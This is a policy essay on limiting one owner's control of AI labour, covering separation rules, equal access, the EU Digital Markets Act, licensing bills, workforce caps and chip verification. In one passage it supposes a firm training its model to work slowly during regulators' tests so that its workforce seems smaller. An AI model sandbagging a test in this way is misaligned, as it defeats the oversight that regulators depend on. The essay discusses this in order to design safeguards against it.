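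The Vanderbilt draft would probably not cover the example firm. The draft exempts private clouds, meaning computers that a company uses for itself, and Ramzanali acknowledges that Meta could keep running its own models in its own data centres. The example firm rents out finished AI workers rather than raw computing power, so it would probably not count as a cloud provider. Even a company that did count could use any number of AI workers to improve its own operations.

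The exemption might also reduce the supply of compute. If a court decided that SpaceX's lease of Colossus 1 was cloud computing, SpaceX would have to choose between leasing chips to Anthropic and developing Grok. It could comply by ending the lease and using the chips itself.

Separation can raise prices as well. Suppose that the number of AI workers customers would rent, in millions, depends on the yearly price *P* in dollars:

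*N* = 45 × (7,000 − *P*) / 1,000

Each worker costs $5,000 to run, nearly all of it for compute. A monopolist that owns both the cloud and the model earns the most by charging $6,000, and customers rent 45 million workers at that price. Now suppose a law splits it into a cloud monopoly and a model monopoly. The cloud company earns the most by charging the model company $6,000, and the model company adds its own margin and charges customers $6,500. Customers then rent only 22.5 million workers, and the two companies together earn less than the single firm did.

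If competition among several cloud companies lowered the price of compute to $5,000, the model company would charge $6,000 again. So this separation helps most where customers already have a choice of cloud suppliers. Ramzanali argues that shareholders might gain from separation, since investors often value a conglomerate at less than its parts, but that gain would not address the concern about customers.

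Only a rule separating AI models from the businesses that use AI workers would clearly cover the example firm's internal workforce. AI Now suggests keeping model developers out of "other markets related to AI". It is unclear whether insurance would count as such a market once AI workers wrote the policies. Under a broad version of the rule, the example firm could keep its rental trade or its 30 businesses, but not both.

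If the firm kept the rental trade, the new owners of the businesses could rent the half a million AI workers that each business needs. The firm would still supply 60 million AI workers, and the index for supply would still be 4,200. But 30 owners, instead of one founder, would decide what the 15 million workers in those businesses did.

If the firm kept the businesses instead, it would have to stop developing models and rent AI workers from another company. The founder would still direct 15 million of them, though the supplier could cut the firm off or make its models refuse some orders.

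| Line | What the example firm gives up | AI workers the founder directs in the 30 businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from cloud | Nothing | 15 million |
| Cloud from models (Vanderbilt draft) | Probably nothing | 15 million |
| Models from other businesses, if the firm keeps the rental trade | The 30 businesses | None |
| Models from other businesses, if the firm keeps the businesses | Model development and the rental trade | 15 million, rented from another developer |

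At $1,000 each, the 45 million rented workers earn $45 billion a year. The 15 million internal workers earn the same, before the businesses' other expenses, if each brings in $8,000 and costs $5,000 to run. Profit therefore would not settle the founder's choice, and a founder who cared about power might well keep the businesses.

A law that barred companies with other businesses only from renting out AI workers could make things worse, because the founder could close the rental trade, keep the model and use all 60 million AI workers internally. The law would therefore have to apply to anyone who develops a frontier model, whether or not they rent it out. But it would also have to allow developers some internal use, at least for research and accounts, and the founder could describe a lobbying campaign as part of running the company.

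### Railways, banks and telephones

The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railways from carrying goods that they had produced or owned, apart from timber and supplies for the railway itself. Before the act, railways that owned coal mines could favour their own coal over that of independent mines. Narechania and Sitaraman cite the act as an example of separation, but it worked slowly. In 1909 the Supreme Court decided that a railway could still carry coal from a company whose shares it owned. Later decisions stopped the more obvious shams, but the government did not separate the Reading railway from its coal company until after a ruling in 1920. In 1936 the Court let US Steel keep both a railway and the steel companies that used it, because the parent company, not the railway, owned the steel companies.

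The founder of the example firm could use the same gap by holding shares in a model company and, separately, in 30 other businesses. The Vanderbilt draft is stricter because it would treat anyone who can appoint a quarter of a cloud company's directors as a cloud provider, so one person could not control both a cloud company and a company in a business closed to cloud providers. A law that separated models from other businesses would need a similar clause.

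Congress has confined national banks to "the business of banking" since the 1860s, and in 1956 it extended the restriction to companies that owned two or more banks. Many companies avoided the 1956 act by owning only one bank, until Congress closed that gap in 1970. Others bought institutions that took deposits but made no commercial loans, which the law did not define as banks, until Congress acted against this in 1987. With these changes, the separation of banking from commerce has largely survived. In 1933 Congress also separated ordinary banking from dealing in securities, but regulators allowed more and more exceptions, and Congress repealed most of what was left in 1999.

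A separation between lines of business can last for generations if the legislature keeps closing gaps in the law. But an AI developer could reorganise its products in months, and Congress took 14 years to close the gap for companies that owned only one bank.

In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission let telephone companies sell data processing only through separate subsidiaries. But telephone exchanges were turning into computers, and it became hard to tell communication from data processing. In 1980 the commission instead distinguished basic transmission from services that added something to it, and in 1986 it began to replace the separate-subsidiary requirement with equal-access rules.

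Narechania and Sitaraman credit this kind of regulation with helping internet businesses grow by stopping the companies that owned the lines from shutting them out. But the economist Jerry Hausman argued that regulation had delayed voice mail for years. He estimated in 1997 that the service was worth more than $1 billion a year to American consumers.

The line between a model and the business that uses it is already unclear. An AI worker that handles insurance claims combines a general model with instructions, stored records and software tools. If the developer supplies all of these, a regulator would have to decide whether it is renting out a model or running part of an insurance company.

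### The same models, at the same time and price

An equal-access duty would let the example firm keep all its businesses but require it to rent AI workers to outsiders on the same terms as its own staff. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest such duties for chips, cloud computing and models. They prefer separation where a company might favour its own businesses, because enforcing equal access requires a regulator to monitor the company or rely on complaints from customers who fear offending it. The two measures can be combined, since a company with no other businesses to favour may still overcharge some customers or turn them away.

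Before the break-up of AT&T, customers of rival long-distance companies often had to dial more than 20 digits to make a call. The settlement required local telephone companies to give all long-distance companies connections equal in type, quality and price to AT&T's. Customers could easily notice a breach, and the local companies no longer had a long-distance business to favour.

Britain tried equal access without full separation. In 2005 the telephone company BT promised that its retail business would buy access to the local network at the same prices, on the same timetable and through the same systems as its rivals. Within a few years those rivals were serving several million homes over BT's lines. But in 2016 the regulator, Ofcom, found that BT could still favour itself when deciding where to invest, and the next year BT agreed to make the network a legally separate company.

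For AI labour, the equal-access duty would apply first to the models. If the example firm's insurance division used a new model, other insurers could rent it from the same day, with the same speed, memory and tools.

Equal prices are harder to achieve. When the insurance division pays the rental division $6,000 for an AI worker, the money stays in the firm, so the founder may not care how high the price is. The regulator would have to check that the insurance division still made a profit after paying that price. This test would reveal the $500 loss per worker in the margin squeeze described earlier.

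The rule would also have to cover shortages. Suppose customers want 60 million AI workers and the firm's own businesses want 20 million, but the firm's chips can run only 60 million. If everyone got three quarters of what they asked for, customers would have 45 million and the firm's businesses 15 million. Both would have a reason to ask for more than they need, so the regulator might base the shares on past use.

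Ramzanali's draft has similar rules for compute. A cloud company could not charge similar customers different prices or put its own affiliates first in a shortage, and it would have to publish its prices. The draft also bans free credits, fees for moving data out, and discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount. The ban on discounts could lead cloud companies to build less. A developer that promises to spend billions over several years makes a data centre less risky to build, and cloud companies could no longer offer it a lower price in return.

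### Why internal use is the hard case

A regulator could check for equal treatment by sending the same tasks through a customer's account and a staff account. Suppose the model solves 700 of 1,000 tasks through the customer's account and 760 through the staff account. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, so the regulator would have good reason to ask for the firm's records. It could then use logs and digital fingerprints to identify which model each division had used.

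An equal-access rule works only if the regulator knows that the developer's internal model exists. A developer has to run a new model internally before release, if only to look for faults, so the duty to share it could begin when staff first use it for ordinary business. But the developer could call a month of insurance work a test. Research is even harder to classify, because using a model to help build its successor is a way of testing it and may also be its most valuable use.

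A fixed grace period of two months, for example, would avoid some of these arguments. But the faster AI improves, the more such a delay would disadvantage customers. If the output of an AI worker doubled every month, customers' AI workers would be only a quarter as productive as the firm's own.

Immediate sharing would weaken the incentive to build better models. In a 2004 case about telephone networks, which Narechania and Sitaraman discuss, the Supreme Court warned that forcing a firm to share the source of its advantage might discourage both the firm and its rivals from investing. A rival that could immediately rent the leader's best AI researchers would have less reason to train its own. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that dominant companies already discourage investment, because investors avoid start-ups that such a company could crush. The net effect on investment probably depends on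 whether developers could charge enough for access to recover the cost of training.

Some models may also be too dangerous to rent to everyone. A model that finds unknown flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or help a thief break into them. An equal-access law would need an exception for such models, but a developer could abuse that exception to keep its best AI workers for itself. The law could make this less tempting by applying the same limit to the developer's own businesses. If a model was too dangerous for insurers to rent, the example firm's insurance division could not use it either, though its safety researchers could still study it.

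Even if the equal-access rule worked perfectly, the founder would still direct 15 million AI workers. Opponents of the founder's lobbying campaign could rent equally good ones, but renting a million would cost them $6 billion a year. The rule might not cover a developer that rented out nothing, because such rules have traditionally applied to companies that offer to serve the public.

### Price limits and easier switching

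Regulators have often set utility prices to cover costs and a reasonable return. For the example firm, training adds $167 to the $5,000 it costs to run an AI worker. A price 10 per cent above that total would be $5,683 instead of $6,000, and customers would save about $14 billion a year. But AI costs fall so quickly that a price could be badly out of date after a year of hearings. Athey and Scott Morton's model suggests that the regulator would have to control access fees as well. If the permitted profit depended on how much the firm had invested, the founder would have a reason to buy more chips than the rental trade needed, and could use the spare ones internally.

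Rules on interoperability, which require different companies' systems to work together, interfere less with a firm's business. Narechania and Sitaraman compare them to the rule that lets people keep their phone number when they switch carriers. With a common interface for AI models, a bank could switch its software from one developer's model to another's, and a developer would gain less by threatening to withdraw its AI workers. The interface could also delay new features that did not fit it.

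They also suggest requiring competitors to improve a shared model through federated learning, in which each firm's data stays on its own computers. If Hadfield and Koh are right that AI workers improve as they work, this would prevent the firm with the largest workforce from keeping all the benefit. It would also make competing AI workers more alike, so they might make the same mistakes.

### The Digital Markets Act

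The European Union's Digital Markets Act already imposes rules of this kind on large digital platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission named Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers and gave them six months to comply, according to *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. Fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

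The act's usual thresholds are at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Neither cloud service had met them, partly because it is hard to count the people behind a contract with a large company. The Commission can still designate a company after an investigation, which in this case took just over a year. A supplier that rented AI workers to businesses would be equally hard to assess by counting users.

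Kirkwood identifies two duties that clearly fit cloud computing. Gatekeepers must let customers switch between the software services on their clouds and move their data out continuously. Few of the other duties were written for cloud computing, and the Commission is still investigating whether the act suits it. For now, the designation does little to guarantee developers equal access to scarce chips, and it lets Amazon keep both its cloud business and its AI models. Amazon plans to challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft has complained that regulators ignored Google Cloud (Foo, 2026, *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules*). The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, has signalled more investigations of AI and cloud services (The News International, 2026, *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA*).

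The act covers AI models less directly. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (April 2026) concluded that the act needed no revision, but that its application to AI and cloud computing needed particular attention. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* explains that the Commission did not add generative AI to the list of services the act covers. A white paper from ICLE, a law and economics research centre, points out that the act may apply to AI features inside a gatekeeper's existing services but does not apply to an independent AI company, however large, whose products fit none of the listed categories.

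In July the Commission said it might designate ChatGPT as a gatekeeper (Bonini, *Chatgpt e Roblox nel mirino dell'UE*, 2026). To do so, it would presumably have to treat ChatGPT as one of the services the act already lists, such as a search engine. The technology industry association CCIA objects to applying the act to generative AI at all. *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous 'Taxonomy Trap'* (Peters, 2026) presents its case for using ordinary competition law after a problem appears.

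The act's record so far partly supports both sides of the argument over equal access. The Commission reports that more than 40 companies have used the new rights to move data, and that smaller web browsers have gained users. But by April 2026 the Commission had opened seven investigations into breaches and fined two companies, Apple and Meta. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) concludes in *Cosmetic compliance* (2026) that gatekeepers probably still break the rules far too often. This fits Narechania and Sitaraman's view that rules on conduct are harder to enforce than a separation.

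Under the act as it stands, the example firm could keep both its rental trade and its 30 businesses. If the Commission found a way to designate the rental trade, the firm would have to make it easier for customers to leave and could not use their private data to compete with them. The founder could still give the 15 million internal AI workers a better model than any customer could rent.

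## Licences and caps on compute or AI workers

Separation and equal-access rules would still let the example firm run as many AI workers as it could get chips for. A legislature could restrict the workforce more directly by requiring a licence or by capping the firm's compute or its number of AI workers.

| Design | What the law restricts | What the example firm could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Training, selling or running a powerful model without permission | Run any number of copies once it has permission |
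| Cap on compute | One owner's share of AI chips | Get more AI workers out of each chip than its rivals do |
| Cap on AI labour | One owner's share of AI workers | Grow as fast as its rivals grow |

Members of Congress have proposed licences, but no legislature seems to have considered a cap on AI labour. Most of the evidence about caps therefore comes from those applied to banks, broadcasters, telephone companies and electricity suppliers.

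### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and published the bill, now H.R. 10538 in the House, about three weeks later. It would permanently ban superintelligence and impose a temporary pause on other advanced AI, followed by a system of permits.

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the later text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system that only matched people at most office work would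 be an excellent AI worker. The earlier wording would have outlawed it, while the later wording seems to allow it until it outperforms them. Both versions limit how capable AI workers may become, but not how many there may be.

The pause and the permits would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such a system. The company would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also forbid systems with certain warning signs, including the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction.

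A threshold of 10²⁵ operations covers many companies besides the frontier developers. An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. The department could move the threshold. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the bill would give the department's secretary full authority to define "advanced" AI as the technology changes.

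The secretary would also have full access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, and individual employees could lose the right to work in the industry for 10 years. A U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal relies on fines instead. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they complied with its disclosure rules, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The example firm earns about $123 million a day on its rented workers after running costs, so the minimum fine would take less than 1 per cent of that and would deter a founder less than the threat of prison.

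When Cappelletti reported that the Sanders-Casar bill faced long odds, Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats have since won a majority, and Wilkins describes the bill as gaining support, though moderate Democrats may not back it. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and could veto it, and an override would need two thirds of both chambers. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants stronger safety rules, praised the sponsors but asked for a more measured approach. ITIF (2026) called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake", arguing that better systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families.

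### The Senate's power to block a model

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a milder bill. It would place a duty of care on developers of the most capable models, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Companies would also have to show that they were taking reasonable precautions, as Rozen (2026) reports in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*.

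The practical difference from the Sanders-Casar bill appears when the agency does not act, for example because it has too few staff. If developers need a permit, they cannot release new models until the agency grants one, whereas if the agency only has the power to block releases, they can go ahead.

The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on the wording, that might prevent states from setting their own caps on AI labour. The talks had stalled by late September, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

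### Why a licence controls conduct but not size

If the example firm used 10²⁶ operations to train its model, that figure would stay the same whether the firm later ran a thousand copies or 60 million. The firm would apply for one charter and answer one set of questions about what the model can do, and could then buy as many chips as it liked.

A pause on development could enlarge AI workforces for a while. Research and training used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If the company had to stop that work and ran its existing models on the idle chips, its AI workforce might roughly double. During the pause, no new company could legally train a competing model above the threshold.

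A developer that kept a model for internal use would still need a charter to build it, but might never need the final approval that Roll Call describes, which comes before public deployment. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. This would help to find dangerous models, but if the example firm's model passed, the founder would still direct 15 million internal AI workers and could immediately set them to lobbying.

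Congress could let the department make a size limit a condition of the charter. The department's inspectors would already have access to data centres, which would give them much of the information they need to estimate how many AI workers a company was running. But officials who can refuse or withdraw a charter have a lot of power themselves. A president could favour friendly AI companies by approving their models quickly and making others wait, so the grounds for refusal would need to be narrow and open to challenge in court.

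### Whether licensing protects incumbents

Critics of licensing often cite the airlines as evidence that it protects existing companies from new competitors. From 1950 to 1974 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly between American states, received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start a scheduled airline and approved none. When Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a licensing agency for AI to the Senate in May 2023, he invited the suspicion that AI developers wanted the same protection.

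The cost of paperwork is probably the weaker part of this charge. Suppose a licence costs each developer $100 million a year in plans, tests and audits. That is $1.67 per worker for the example firm, with its 60 million AI workers, and $100 per worker for a rival with 1 million. But if each developer spends $10 billion on training, that already comes to $167 per worker for the firm and $10,000 for the rival, and a rival that can survive that difference can probably afford the licence too.

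Delay could hurt newcomers much more. A start-up that rents 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour each and waits six months for permission spends about $880 million on them. An established developer can use its chips to serve customers with last year's model while it waits. If licensing drove the example firm's two smallest rivals out of business and nobody replaced their workers, the firm's share would rise from 60 to 75 per cent even though it had added no AI workers.

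Supporters reply that a threshold can exempt small developers, though 10²⁵ operations looks too low for that if the chips cost only $14 million. Congress could also set deadlines for decisions. Casar answers that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk. The letter from ARI and its allies asks for binding standards that the government sets and independent auditors check, which addresses the fear that incumbents would write the rules. Such standards would help, but an agency would still have to hire people who understand frontier models, and many of them have worked for the frontier developers.

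Narechania and Sitaraman want more competition in AI but still recommend licences, because the government can attach duties to them. The airline record suggests that the rules would also have to protect newcomers, for example by requiring the licensing agency to publish its reasons whenever it rejects one. Without such protection, licensing could make models safer but the market more concentrated.

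### Limits on ownership in other industries

A cap restricts one owner and leaves others free to grow, unlike a general freeze. The U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would halt new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. Under that freeze, the example firm would keep its 60 per cent, and its existing data centres would become more valuable.

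The best-known American cap applies to banks. Under a 1994 law, a banking group generally may not buy a bank in another state if it would then hold more than 10 per cent of the country's insured deposits. In 2010 Congress added a limit on mergers that would give one company more than 10 per cent of the financial industry's liabilities. Both limits still apply, but neither stops a bank from growing by attracting new customers, and JPMorgan Chase has held more than 10 per cent of deposits for years. Exceptions for failing banks also let it buy First Republic in 2023. A similar cap on AI labour would stop the example firm from buying its rivals, which merger law would probably do anyway, but the firm could still buy chips and start another 60 million AI workers.

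Since 2004 US federal law has barred any company from owning television stations that together can reach more than 39 per cent of households with a television. Regulators count only half of the households that a UHF station reaches, because UHF signals used to be weaker. Digital broadcasting ended that disadvantage in 2009, but the discount remained, so the broadcaster Nexstar could reach about 70 per cent of households and still count as roughly within the limit. In March 2026 the staff of the Federal Communications Commission waived the limit to let Nexstar buy a rival, Tegna, which gave the two a combined reach of around 80 per cent. The cap remains law, but regulators now appear to treat it as negotiable.

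US radio offers some evidence that a cap can work while it lasts. Until 1996 a company could own at most 40 stations nationwide. Congress then removed the national limit but kept limits on the number of stations in each local market, and by the early 2000s Clear Channel owned more than 1,200 stations.

The closest precedent for a compute cap is the US cap on mobile phone spectrum, which is also an input that every competitor needs. From 1994 the Federal Communications Commission let one company hold no more than 45 of the 180 megahertz then available for mobile service in most areas, which left room for at least four companies. A carrier could still serve more callers with the same spectrum by building more masts, much as a developer can run more AI workers on the same chips by improving its model. The commission ended the cap on 1 January 2003 and began reviewing deals case by case, looking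 more closely when a buyer would hold more than about a third of the suitable spectrum. The six national carriers of that time have since become three. Mergers might have reduced the number even under the cap, but the merging companies would have had to give up more spectrum.

Unlike these rules, the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 broke up companies that were already too large. By 1932 eight holding companies controlled nearly three quarters of the privately owned electricity business, often through long chains of companies. If half the shares are enough for control at each level, a chain of four levels lets someone control a power company by putting up a sixteenth of its capital. The act limited the number of levels and restricted each holding company to one connected electricity system and closely related businesses.

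Under the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, the Securities and Exchange Commission could break up a holding company without proving that it had monopolised anything. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1946, and the number of holding companies under the act fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. But the act set no maximum size. It generally limited each holding company to one connected utility system, and that test would not divide an AI workforce, because any data centre can connect to any other. Congress repealed the act in 2005 and left regulators mainly with a right to inspect the companies' books.

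Only one recent rule has limited how a company distributes its AI chips. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule that gave trusted American cloud companies easier access to foreign sites if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, at least 75 per cent in the United States and close allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. These percentages did not cap a company's total number of chips. A company with 2 million H100-equivalents could have placed 140,000 in a single country outside the group, and one with 4 million could have placed 280,000. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

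### Designing a 30 per cent cap

Suppose the example firm's country bars anyone from controlling more than 30 per cent of the country's AI workers. Unlike the bank limit, this cap applies to ordinary growth as well as purchases.

The authority would first have to estimate how many AI workers each company has. It could do this from the compute the company uses for inference and the compute its models need for a standard set of tasks. The counts would be rough, but shares are easier to estimate because they stay correct if the authority overestimates every workforce by the same factor, even threefold. Errors that affect one company more than others would distort the shares. If the authority counted only 48 million of the example firm's 60 million workers but all of its rivals', it would calculate a share of 55 per cent. That would not change the outcome for this firm, but an error of the same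 size could change it for a firm close to the limit.

Next, the authority has to attribute each worker to somebody. If it chooses whoever sets the worker's daily tasks, the founder has only the 15 million internal workers, or 15 per cent, and the cap changes nothing. The law could instead attribute workers to the person with final control, meaning whoever would prevail in a dispute over what the workers do. All 60 million would then count as the founder's, because the firm can retrain the model behind its rented workers and take the workers back as contracts end.

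This rule adds up what a person controls across companies. The 1935 act presumed that anyone with at least 10 per cent of the votes in a utility controlled it, though the person could try to prove otherwise. American broadcasting rules generally count stakes of 5 per cent or more. Under a similar presumption, a court-ordered split of a firm would not lower the founder's total if the founder still controlled both halves.

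The figure of 30 per cent is partly arbitrary. It matches the share that the Supreme Court used against the Philadelphia banks, and it guarantees at least four owners, since three could hold no more than 90 per cent between them. The concentration index could still be as high as 2,800, with shares of 30, 30, 30 and 10 per cent. Under a cap of *k* per cent, the index cannot exceed 100 × *k*, so guaranteeing an index below 1,800 would take a cap of about 18 per cent.

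A cap set as a share of all AI workers also does little to limit absolute power. If the country came to have a billion AI workers, a 30% cap would let one person control 300 million. A legislature mainly worried about political power might prefer a fixed number, but it would have to defend that number again every few years as the economy grew.

### Transferring AI workers or shutting them down

The authority could order the firm to transfer 30 million AI workers to its rivals, 10 million to each. In practice the firm would hand over chips or leases, and perhaps the right to use its model. The total would stay at 100 million, and the four companies would have shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent. The index would fall from 4,200 to 2,600.

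The transfer could reduce the total number of workers. If the rivals' models needed 25 per cent more compute for each worker, the same chips would run only 24 million workers instead of 30 million. The firm would then have 30 million of the 94 million workers, or 32 per cent, and would have to give up slightly more chips unless it also licensed its model.

If the firm shut workers down instead, the total would shrink along with the firm. Its rivals have 40 million, so the number it could keep, *x* million, follows from

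*x* / (*x* + 40) = 0.3

*x* = 12 / 0.7 ≈ 17.1

The firm would have to shut down almost 43 million AI workers, cutting the country's total to 57 million. The largest rival's 20 million would then be 35 per cent of the total. If that rival had to shrink too, each company would end up with 15 million workers, and a law aimed at one founder would have halved the country's AI labour to 50 million.

The authority could also stop the firm from growing until its share fell to 30 per cent. If its rivals doubled their workforces each year, except where the cap limited the largest of them, the fall would take two years.

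| Order (workers in millions) | Example firm | Largest rival | Other two rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer 30 million workers | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Shut workers down, with the cap on the example firm only | 17.1 | 20 | 20 | 57.1 |
| Shut workers down, with the cap on everyone | 15 | 15 | 20 | 50 |
| Freeze the firm until rivals grow | 60 | 60 | 80 | 200 |

The freeze wastes nothing, but the founder keeps all 60 million workers, and the rivals may not grow that fast. A transfer seems best where the rivals have the staff and electricity to use the extra capacity. Shutting workers down makes sense only if the authority also wants less AI labour in total.

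The firm could comply without moving any chips by giving customers contracts it could not cancel and their own copies of the model on computers run by somebody else. The AI workers running on those copies would then count as the customers'. If the firm did this for 30 million of its 45 million rented workers, it would meet the cap, and an insurer that depended on the firm would no longer have to fear losing its AI workers.

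But the cap alone would not reduce the number of workers the founder directs internally, because the firm would first give up the workers it rents out and keep its internal 15 million. A founder who valued power more than revenue could stop renting out workers and use the whole allowance of 30 million internally, twice as many as before. To prevent this, the law would need a second, lower limit on internal use, perhaps 5 per cent. Even that would allow 5 million AI workers, five times as many as in the lobbying campaign described earlier.

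A cap can also weaken competition near the limit. A firm with exactly 30 per cent gains nothing by cutting its prices, because it is not allowed to serve the customers it would attract. Its rivals could also hurt it by shrinking, since the firm would have to shed about 430,000 AI workers for every million they shut down. Averaging the shares over a year would soften this effect and stop firms from switching workers off just before a count.

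A cap on compute would be easier to administer but would constrain a firm with efficient models less. If the example firm's models needed half as much compute per worker as its rivals' models, it could run 46 per cent of the AI workers on 30 per cent of the inference compute. The cap might suit a legislature that cared mostly about who gets scarce chips. It would also give the firm a stronger incentive to make its models efficient, which is good for customers but defeats a limit on AI labour.

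### Affiliates, foreign data centres and better models

A founder could try to stay below a cap by dividing AI workers among companies that look independent. Shares are the easiest connection to find, but control can also come from a loan that the lender may call in at any time, an option to buy the company, or a lease of chips the company needs. SpaceX had a compute agreement with Cursor's parent and an exclusive option to buy it before SpaceX owned any of the company. The law could count a company's AI workers as the founder's whenever such contracts let the founder overrule its managers. It could do little about informal influence, such as a chief executive who does what the founder wants out of friendship.

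Foreign data centres are a larger loophole. If the law counted only AI workers running on domestic chips, the example firm could move 43 million of them abroad and meet the cap with the remaining 17 million. Customers would notice little more than a slight delay, and the founder would direct as many workers as before. A rule like the one in the 2025 export regulation would make this harder. If the firm had to keep half its compute at home, it would still have 30 million of the 70 million domestic workers, or 43 per cent, which is above the cap.

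The better solution is to count a firm's AI workers wherever they run, as a condition of doing business in the country. The European Union similarly bases fines on a company's worldwide turnover. But the authority would need help from foreign governments to inspect data centres abroad, and a government that earned money from them might be reluctant to help.

A firm's AI workforce would also grow, without a new chip or contract, each time the firm released a model that needed less compute per worker. If an authority tested models once a year, its estimate of the workforce could be far out of date by the next test. The firm might also train a model to work slowly during the test, so that each chip seemed to support fewer workers. Volkswagen used a similar method in its diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test. An authority could guard against such cheating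 by comparing its test results with logs of ordinary work.

### What chip reporting and customer checks could verify

Chips are the easiest part of an AI workforce to track, because a few companies design nearly all of the advanced ones and even fewer factories make them. A legislature could require sellers to report every large delivery and owners to report every resale. A registry of these reports would let regulators calculate the largest AI workforce each owner could run, though they would also need to survey the millions of chips already in use.

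Software could help confirm that chips were where their owners said. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away. An owner could delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away but could not make it seem nearer. This test would reveal that chips were missing from a registered data centre, but not where they had gone.

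Chip records would not show who rents the capacity, so the authority would also need checks on cloud customers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report large training runs, but the Biden administration left office without making the rule final. A cap would also require checks on domestic customers and reports on inference. The authority would have to track subleases too. SpaceX, for example, could report that Anthropic rents Colossus 1, but only Anthropic could report which of its own customers used the chips. Many of those customers would object to giving a government so much detail about their business.

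Even with both kinds of record, an authority would know only how many AI workers a company could run. To find out whether they were training a model, handling insurance claims or writing to legislators, it would need the company's logs and a way to check that the logs were complete.

Verification would work best against large violations. At the rate estimated for Colossus 1, a million AI workers need about 70 megawatts, so a company that hid 10 million would have to conceal a 700-megawatt power supply. A hidden force of 100,000 would need only 7 megawatts and could run unnoticed inside a data centre that the company had declared.

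## Public ownership, taxes and public compute

Instead of capping how many AI workers one owner may have, a government could take part of the profit or a say in what the AI workers do. An ordinary share gives its holder both, through dividends and votes for directors, but a company can also issue shares without votes, like Amazon's nonvoting stock in Anthropic. The "golden share" that the US government took in US Steel in 2025 lets the president veto plant closures but gives the government no part of the profit.

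### The Sanders proposal

In June 2026, U.S. Senator Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill to put half of each large AI company under public ownership. It would impose a tax that companies pay in their own shares. The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and similar equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations.

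The companies would issue new shares to a public fund. As the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would issue another 100, halving every existing owner's stake. The rule would apply separately to each class of share, so if a founder held shares with ten votes each, the fund would get an equal number of ten-vote shares. If the company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund the same number.

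A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and name as many directors as those votes allowed. The president would choose its members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and could dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect. No more than four members could come from one party. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders describes the aim as equal representation on each board. The public directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

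Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year on direct payments, health care, education and housing. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, puts the first payout at more than $1,000 a person, or about $350 billion in all.

It is unclear where that cash would come from. Under the bill, no payout can force the fund to sell shares. But because the fund would own half the shares, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. That total is more than 20 times Anthropic's yearly revenue at its early 2026 rate. Chipmakers earn much more, but the early payments would probably be far below $1,000 unless the commission chose to sell shares and give up the votes attached to them.

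Roll Call (2026) thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Like the superintelligence ban, it will lapse when that Congress ends.

### Half of the example firm

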